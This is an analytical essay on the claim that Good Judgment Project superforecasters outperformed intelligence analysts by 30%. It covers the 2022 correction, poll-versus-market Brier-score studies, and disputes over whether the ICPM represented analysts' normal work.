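In March 2022, technicalities and colleagues called the 30% claim "a common misconception". Their review of the evidence on forecasters and experts took about two person-weeks. They were 85% confident that GJP's lead came partly from a better way of combining forecasts. However, the first version of the review repeated half of the error by crediting the lead to superforecasters.

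Tim Oliver pointed this out in the comments the next day. Misha Yagudin, one of the reviewers, quoted the 2017 sentence in reply and argued that GJP's researchers knew their own study best. He added that an algorithm weighting people by past accuracy should perform at least as well as superforecasters. Oliver answered that the 2017 sentence was wrong. The reviewers then replaced "superforecasters" with "the Good Judgment Project's best-performing aggregation method". On March 14 they reported that Good Judgment Inc had confirmed Oliver's point that the study had no superforecaster-only pool.

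Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler replied publicly for the company, admitting that imprecise language on its website had added to the confusion. They said they had no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. They stood by the 34.7% as a result for GJP's best methods, and the study supports that. But in their summary they credited the margin to "Superforecasting methods", applying the company's trademark to a pool of mostly ordinary volunteers.

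### How much of the gap came from the method

The reviewers' main objection was that the analysts had used a worse tool. Small play-money markets tend to be less accurate than polls combined by a good algorithm, so the 34.7% may reflect the tool rather than the people. The near-tie between GJP's own market and the ICPM supports this. Yagudin thought it plausible that applying GJP's algorithm to the analysts' forecasts would have improved them "quite dramatically".

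Nobody has tried that with analysts, but Dana, Atanasov and colleagues did something similar with GJP's season-three volunteers in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (2019). They asked 535 people whom GJP had randomly assigned to a prediction market to state a probability each time they placed an order, so they could compare market prices with a poll of the same traders on 113 yes-or-no questions. They had set the algorithm's parameters on earlier data.

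| How the traders' judgments were combined | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated probabilities | 0.283 |
| Most recent 20% only | 0.249 |
| With added weight for past accuracy | 0.217 |
| With extremizing as well (the full algorithm) | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of market price and full algorithm | 0.210 |

Goldstein and colleagues had found the same order, with the simple average worst, market prices in the middle and the algorithm best. In their study one group of people produced all three results, so differences in method are enough to explain the order, but not the size of the gap between the ICPM and All Surveys Logit. The full algorithm's error was only 7.5% lower than the market's, and the difference was not statistically significant. (The paper's text gives 12%, which does not match its scores.) The same percentage improvement would have lowered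 the ICPM's error from about 0.23 to 0.21, still far from the 0.15 of All Surveys Logit.

Polls may be more accurate than this experiment suggests. Its traders saw the market price before they stated a probability, and they worked alone, while many of GJP's poll forecasters worked in teams. The larger experiment in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* found that team polls beat markets, but its markets matched traders through posted bids, whereas the ICPM used software that always offered to trade. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared the two designs in season three and found the ICPM's type more accurate, especially on questions that attracted few traders. The larger experiment therefore probably overstates the ICPM's disadvantage against team polls.

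Atanasov and colleagues also provide the best evidence on talent. In season four, GJP ran polls and markets for both superforecasters and ordinary volunteers, all on the same 136 questions. The markets used the ICPM's pricing rule.

| | Ordinary volunteers | Superforecasters | Superforecasters' error lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.215 | 0.173 | 20% |
| Team polls, full algorithm | 0.203 | 0.156 | 23% |
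| Polls' error lower by | 6% | 10% | |

Using superforecasters clearly reduced error, by about 21% overall, even though the ordinary crowds were more than three times as large. The difference between polls and markets was not statistically significant. Even a simple average of the superforecasters' polls beat the full algorithm applied to ordinary volunteers by 15%.

Superforecaster polls had 27% less error than markets of ordinary forecasters, the closest published parallel to the 34.7% figure. The switch from markets to polls accounts for between a fifth and a third of that reduction, depending on whether the method or the people are changed first, and the change of people accounts for the rest. If season three was similar, the polling method explains less than half of GJP's lead over the ICPM, and the superforecasters in the pool probably explain much of the rest. This estimate is rough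 because All Surveys Logit mixed ordinary forecasters with superforecasters, and because GJP did not assign superforecasters to polls and markets at random. Of the 107 who were already working in elite teams, 85 chose to stay in polls.

Good Judgment Inc found no significant difference between the superforecaster market and All Surveys Logit in season four. This is further evidence against a severe handicap for markets, which should have left the superforecaster market well behind. But 136 questions are too few to detect a modest handicap. Atanasov and colleagues could not establish a difference between superforecaster polls and markets either, even though the polls' error was 10% lower.

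The superforecasters' talent does not support the popular claim, however. GJP's ordinary traders roughly tied with the analysts, and its superforecasters were the top 2% of a much larger group. No published account describes a similar selection among the ICPM's traders. A fair test of the people would compare superforecasters with the best 2% of analysts, using the same algorithm for both. The closest test comes from public health. In an unpublished extension of a study of disease forecasts, cited by technicalities and colleagues, a crowd of skilled forecasters outperformed a crowd of experts by about 3%.

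### Objections to the market and the scoring

Goldstein and colleagues picked All Surveys Logit after seeing the scores, but the season four results are further evidence that this did not distort their result much. GJP set that season's algorithms using data from earlier seasons, and two different versions scored 0.156 and 0.157 for superforecasters. The small difference suggests that the choice among good formulas matters little.

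Thin trading is a more serious concern. Christian Ruhl, commenting on the review, quoted a warning from his own white paper that classified markets limit who can take part and so need software to keep trading going. Dana and colleagues found that polls beat prices by the most when buyers' and sellers' offers were far apart and when the deadline was months away. Thin trading may therefore have hurt the ICPM on obscure, long-running questions. But the ICPM had such software, and its several hundred regulars made it about as large as GJP's season-four market for ordinary volunteers, which had 404 traders. The superforecaster market was more accurate with only 122, so a small market can do well if its traders are good.

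Ruhl also doubted that the ICPM measured expertise. Traders chose their own questions, so an expert on politics in the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the ruble. Some analysts may have stayed within their fields, while others may have treated the market as a game or a break from work. No published data show which was more common. Mandel notes that the ICPM probably attracted analysts who enjoy forecasting and are comfortable with numbers, which could have improved its results. Its traders may have been better forecasters than the average analyst but less expert on a given question than the analyst who would normally handle it.

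GJP paid more than the $150 that Oliver mentioned. According to Atanasov and colleagues, active forecasters received a $250 gift certificate in each season after the first, and returning forecasters received another $100. The ICPM used points to avoid conflicts of interest. GJP's market traders received the same payments as its other forecasters, so the larger sums do not make pay a likelier explanation for the algorithm's lead.

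The most technical objection is that averaging a forecaster's score over the days a question is open can reward exaggeration when the question might close early. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that a coup will happen on day ten of a 100-day question, and no chance of one later. Each daily forecast makes up a tenth of her score if the coup happens, because the question then closes, but only a hundredth if it doesn't. Her forecasts for the first ten days therefore count ten times as much if the coup happens, and she gets the best expected score by forecasting 71%.

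GJP ranked its poll forecasters by this score, so they had a reason to report higher probabilities than they believed. The ICPM's traders earned points from trades and had no such reason. This difference could have favored GJP's polls, but nobody has measured the effect. Even with any such advantage, the unweighted average of those polls did worse than the ICPM. The problem doesn't affect the near-tie between the two markets, because neither market's traders had this incentive.

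### Whether the market represented analysts' normal work

Intelligence analysts mostly write reports. The ICPM was a side activity that had little influence on those reports. One official told Samotin and colleagues that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence products had ever cited it. Beating the ICPM therefore means beating analysts at their usual work only if the market was at least as accurate as the reports.

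Stastny and Lehner concluded that the ICPM, a prediction market, was more accurate than the intelligence reports. The 41 reports were consensus judgments by specialists from several agencies. Of the 99 questions, 71 were precisely worded and 28 kept the reports' vaguer language. One to four experienced analysts handled each question. Each analyst gave a personal forecast, read the report, estimated the probability it implied, adjusted that estimate for later events and then gave an updated personal forecast. The researchers compared the implied probabilities with the ICPM's prices on the same day. On average, the market's prices were off by 30 percentage points and the reports' implied probabilities by 42.

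The market had fresher information, since administrators posted the questions 13 to 237 days after the reports came out, but that doesn't seem to explain its lead. If later news were the cause, one would expect the lead to grow with the delay, but it shrank from 17 points when the delay was 35 days or less to 2 points when it was more than 50 days. The reports' average miss fell only to 39 points when readers were allowed to take later events into account.

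Mandel argued that the study had mostly measured the readers' own judgment, because it is hard to state a forecast and then ignore it while judging what a long report implies. The readers' personal forecasts correlated at 0.52 with the probabilities they attributed to the reports, and the readers who forecast best also attributed the most accurate probabilities to the reports. His reanalysis gives average Brier scores of 0.252 for the reports as interpreted, 0.188 for the ICPM and 0.194 for the readers' own forecasts before they opened the reports. Individual analysts working alone had therefore matched the market, and after reading the reports they averaged 0.150, which was better than the market but not significantly.

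These scores seem to use the 0-to-1 version of the Brier score, because a market that missed by an average of 30 points could hardly score as low as 0.188 on the tournament's 0-to-2 scale. On that scale, the ICPM's score is about 0.38, much worse than the 0.23 it scored against GJP on ACE's questions. The researchers used prices from early in the period each question was open, and Stastny and Lehner thought their questions were unusually hard. The ICPM's accuracy on ACE's questions may therefore be a poor guide to how well it, or GJP, would have forecast the subjects of intelligence reports.

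Lehner and Stastny (2019) replied in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)* that two forecasts of the same event will correlate even if neither influences the other. If someone guesses Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies a website's forecast, the two lists will be similar because both show summer as warmer than winter. To remove this effect, they compared each reader's personal forecasts with the probabilities that other readers attributed to the reports. The correlation averaged 0.26, compared with 0.43 when the forecasts and attributed probabilities came from the same reader. The difference between the squares of these correlations suggests that personal opinion explains about 12% of the variation in the readers' interpretations.

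They also argued that because a report has no single correct probability, it is fair to judge the report by how readers interpret it. This is a reasonable test of how well reports communicate, but a weaker test of how well their authors forecast. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, readers' interpretations differed by at least 50 percentage points. The reply does not address Mandel's finding that individual analysts did as well as the market.

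Other evidence is more favorable to written intelligence reports. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, converted the verbal probabilities in 2,013 forecasts from such reports into numbers. They found that these probabilities closely matched how often the events happened, although the forecasts were somewhat too cautious. US agencies could settle much of this by scoring their own estimates, but Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that they do not do so systematically.

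GJP's win over the ICPM therefore doesn't reliably show that GJP beat analysts at their normal work. That inference also requires the ICPM to have beaten the reports, which is disputed, and the two studies used different kinds of questions.

### The claim after the correction

Atanasov and colleagues, including Mellers and Tetlock, repeated the claim in 2024, after the 2022 correction. They wrote that elite forecasters in team polls had been more accurate than professional analysts with classified information, and cited a study by Goldstein and colleagues that had no separate elite group.

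In July 2026, Servan-Schreiber wrote in a Bloomberg opinion column, *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (2026), that superforecasters had "outperformed the professionals by 30%". He runs the prediction market Hypermind, and the 2022 reviewers had thanked him for comments on their work. He also wrote that the amateurs' combined forecasts, produced by sophisticated algorithms, had "rivaled" the analysts' market, the ICPM. This mixes up two results, because GJP's own market roughly tied with the ICPM, while its algorithm beat the ICPM by about a third.

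Good Judgment Inc has partly corrected its wording. In a copy of its track-record page stored in 2026, the company credits "Good Judgment" rather than superforecasters, but still describes the losing side as "intelligence analysts" rather than a market in which analysts traded.

No newer direct comparison appears to have been published, and the ICPM cannot provide one because it closed in 2020. Outsiders can re-score GJP's forecasts, which are public in Harvard's Dataverse archive, but not the ICPM's, because much of the information about the ICPM remains classified.
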